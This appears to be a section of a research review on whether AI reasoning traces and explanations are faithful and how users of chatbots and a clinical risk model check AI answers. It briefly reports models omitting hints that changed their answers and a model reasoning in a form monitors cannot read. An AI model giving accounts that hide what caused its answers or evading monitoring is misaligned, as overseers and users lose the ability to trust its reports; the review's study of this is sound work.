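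*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that a faithful explanation should reveal the model's criteria and so help an observer predict what it will do. It therefore treats predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth are more cautious, and say that an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up afterwards. Their view is better supported, since explanations from other families of models provided most of the same benefit.

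An unfaithful explanation could pass a test of whether it helps people predict the model. Suppose a booking site sorts its hotels by review score, and its assistant always recommends the first one but says it chose the hotel because guests praise it. A reader who believes this will predict every recommendation correctly as long as the list stays in that order, even though the assistant never considers the reviews.

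Successful prediction is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if the altered questions separate the stated reason from other possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues did this in an example about code. Google's Gemma 3 27B misread what a short function did in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it doesn't show how the model processed them. The researchers say they test claims about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

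A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful either. GPT-4 may have reasoned about pork when it answered the question about the BLT, then approached the one about pork belly differently. Models also give different answers to the same question, so for Qwen3 32B, even a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. Predictors that read its explanations achieved 36%. An explanation can also be faithful but too complicated to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it.

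Predicting a model helps someone decide whether to rely on its answer mainly if it reveals where the model goes wrong. A programmer who learns that Gemma is misled by the names "max" and "min" knows to check its answers about code that uses them. But a student who correctly predicts GPT-4's next answer without knowing whether it is true still can't tell whether to accept it.

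## Evidence from AI assistants in everyday use

Users of AI assistants usually see less of a model's reasoning than participants in many experiments did. In the Claude app, for example, users have to click to see even a summary. In a study of almost half a million exchanges with chatbots, users visibly questioned or disputed about 29% of the answers they engaged with, but the researchers did not record whether those answers gave reasons.

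### What Claude and ChatGPT show

According to Anthropic's current help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, the Claude app shows a timer while the model reasons and an expandable "Thinking" section above the response. Clicking the section opens a summary of the reasoning. Users who don't click it see only the answer and any reasons it includes.

Many people also use these models through other companies' products. Anthropic says in *Thinking*, a guide for developers of such products, that no setting returns the full reasoning trace. Developers can get a summary, but for Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models they have to ask for it. Leaving out the summary lets the answer start to appear sooner.

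OpenAI also withholds the full trace from developers and returns a summary only on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how users can choose how much the model reasons, but not how the app displays the reasoning. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reports that in early 2025 ChatGPT displayed reasoning steps for the o3-mini model, and that OpenAI began to show more of them under pressure from rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

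ChatGPT can now begin a response while the model is still reasoning, then add detail. Because part of the answer comes before part of the reasoning, such a response is neither explanation-first nor answer-first.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, give developers the full reasoning trace. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the trace to users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model.

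### A summary can go wrong in two ways

Anthropic tells Claude users that the summary of Claude's reasoning trace can help them verify how Claude reached its conclusion. That depends on whether the trace is faithful and whether the summary reflects the trace.

There is good reason to doubt the first. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer. Newer models don't necessarily disclose more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that Astra does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Neither a trace nor a summary would show that part.

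Anthropic says that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of a model's reasoning and that a different model writes the summary. OpenAI makes no such claim about its summaries.

A summary can be accurate and still omit the cause of the answer. Suppose the hotel assistant's trace reads, "The first hotel is at the top of the list and its reviews are good, so I'll pick that one." A summary might read, "The assistant chose a hotel with good reviews." That is accurate, but it omits the list order, which decided the choice even though it looks like a passing remark in the trace. If the trace never mentioned list order, no summary of it could be expected to do so.

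Summaries can leave out hints that the trace mentions, adding to the omissions in the trace itself. In Young's tests of open models, about 70% of traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer. If summaries kept four out of five of those mentions, readers would learn of the hint in only about 56% of cases. The real share that summaries keep could be higher or lower, and users can't work it out because they never see the trace.

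A summary may also do little to help people check an answer. In OpenAI's example for developers, a model is asked for the capital of France. The summary calls the answer a well-known fact, then discusses whether to add a hint of the city's charm. It gives no evidence that the capital is Paris.

### When users question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied how users reply to AI answers in 98,007 English-language conversations. About 45,000 came from ShareChat, a collection of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity conversations that users had shared publicly. The other 53,000 came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations with ChatGPT. The most recent conversations are from October 2025, so the data doesn't cover current models.

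The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 exchanges, and had a language model label the messages. The labels were checking, for users who asked questions such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"; challenging, for those who said the answer was wrong or offered a correction; and accepting, for those who carried on without doing either. About a quarter of the exchanges fitted none of these labels, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the user didn't engage with it. In the remaining 368,644, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

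The true rate is probably somewhat higher. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the messages wrongly labelled as accepting were checks or challenges, the rate would be about 40%.

Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were right, so their study can't measure overreliance. Users could question 29% of answers and still accept most of the wrong ones.

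To find out which features of an answer went with checking, the researchers compared the ratio of checks to acceptances with and without each feature:

relative risk ratio = [P(check) / P(accept) with the feature] / [P(check) / P(accept) without it]

If users normally check 10 answers for every 100 they accept, a ratio of 1.2 means they check 12 when the feature is present. The researchers calculated the same ratio for challenges and adjusted both ratios for the conversation's opening topic, the answer's length and position in the conversation, and the model or platform.

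| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests that the user verify something | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Comes with a reasoning trace | 1.21 (could be chance) | 1.28 |
| Mentions research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
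| Expresses confidence | 0.96 (could be chance) | 1.08 |

Nearly every feature was associated with more checking and more challenging, but the features may not have caused either. A user who has just asked for a source is likely to get a web address in the next answer, and is also likely to be in a questioning mood. After checking one answer, users checked or challenged the next in 39% of exchanges, compared with 18% after accepting one. This could explain some of the high ratios for web addresses. Only 1.3% of answers included a web address, while 31.9% mentioned research, experts or reports, so answers often claimed support without linking to it.

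In ShareChat, users challenged answers with a reasoning trace more often than answers without one (a ratio of 1.50), but in WildChat they did so less often (0.86). The two collections cover different models and users and preserve different parts of the original display. The researchers also counted a trace whenever the record contained one, whether or not the user had opened it.

The study has separate categories for web addresses, mentions of authority, expressions of uncertainty and reasoning traces, but none for reasons given in the answer itself. An answer with four reasons could therefore be coded the same as one with none. Biswas and Lin also analysed one feature at a time, so the ratio for uncertainty includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany it, such as a disclaimer or a longer discussion of the evidence.

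All the features together were poor predictors of what users would do next, scoring 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The user's opening topic and purpose, together with the position in the conversation, were slightly better but still poor predictors, scoring 0.592.

### Who does the questioning

Much of the questioning occurred in a small share of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least about 71% of answers. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those about writing (5.2%). This may be because users can tell immediately when code doesn't run, whereas whether a paragraph is dull is a matter of taste.

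Users challenged 34.6% of answers when they had challenged the previous one, and 10.1% when they had accepted it. About three-quarters of this gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, so most of it arose because some conversations contained more challenges than others. Perhaps the user was sceptical, the subject was hard or the assistant kept making mistakes. Comparing challenged answers with accepted ones therefore also compares different people and tasks.

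The logs also omit much of what users do. Someone who checks an answer elsewhere, finds it is right and carries on counts as accepting it without question. Users who stop believing the assistant and close the window don't count at all, because they send no next message. The logs don't record whether anyone clicked a link or acted on the advice. And people who share conversations publicly may choose the ones in which the assistant did something impressive or absurd.

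### What clinicians wanted to see

Observing people at work can reveal some things that logs don't record. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The system is not a chatbot and gives no written reasons. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw its estimates only after deciding on further treatment.

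The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of how the model worked. When asked, though, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed. The developers then showed them the risk estimate alone and waited for questions. For the first infant, the estimate was 1%, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. For the second, the estimate was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

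The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same signs, so the developers added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch. The third infant's overall estimated risk was 8%, but the graph showed a rise near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

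The hardest case was the eighth infant, whose risk of cerebral palsy the model estimated at 76% when the clinicians thought it was low. One clinician's first thought was "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

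Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians wanted to compare the model's predictions with their own judgement, and did not need to know how it worked internally. This finding resembles that of the maze experiments, in which a highlighted path helped because people could check it. The graph showed the clinicians where to look, and they had the expertise to judge what they found.

But the graph did not show what had led to the model's estimates. A clinician who sees a clenched fist in a high-risk stretch may assume that the model detected it too, but something else in those five seconds could have raised the estimate. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of understanding. Clinicians may then rely too much on the model when it seems to reason as they do, and blame themselves when its estimate differs from their own judgment.

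The study can't show whether the graph improved decisions. It involved very few people, and the paper does not report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy, so the extra attention could have been a useful precaution or a response to a false alarm. The evidence that the clinicians trusted the system comes from the researchers' observations and interviews. Two of the paper's authors were among the people studied, and the hospital and university may profit from the system.

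### How everyday use differs from the experiments

In most experiments on reliance, participants judged one answer after another, and in several they earned money for accuracy. Chatbot users usually want something else, such as a recipe or working code, and nobody asks them whether they accept the answer. They probably read explanations less carefully than participants do, especially when they have to click to see them. Even in experiments, participants often didn't look at extra information if they had to request it.

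Some users have much stronger reasons to be careful than participants working for a 25-cent bonus. The clinicians, for example, were responsible for a child's care. They could also replay the video, examine the infant again and consult one another, while participants in many experiments had only the text. Chatbot users can ask a follow-up question, search the web or run the code. An explanation that fails to help in an experiment might still help a user who can check it.

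Experiments also tend to include far more AI mistakes than people would encounter with a good assistant, and some researchers tell participants after each decision whether they were right. Someone who has used an assistant for months without noticing an error has less reason to look for one. People may therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers in everyday use than in experiments, even though they encounter fewer.
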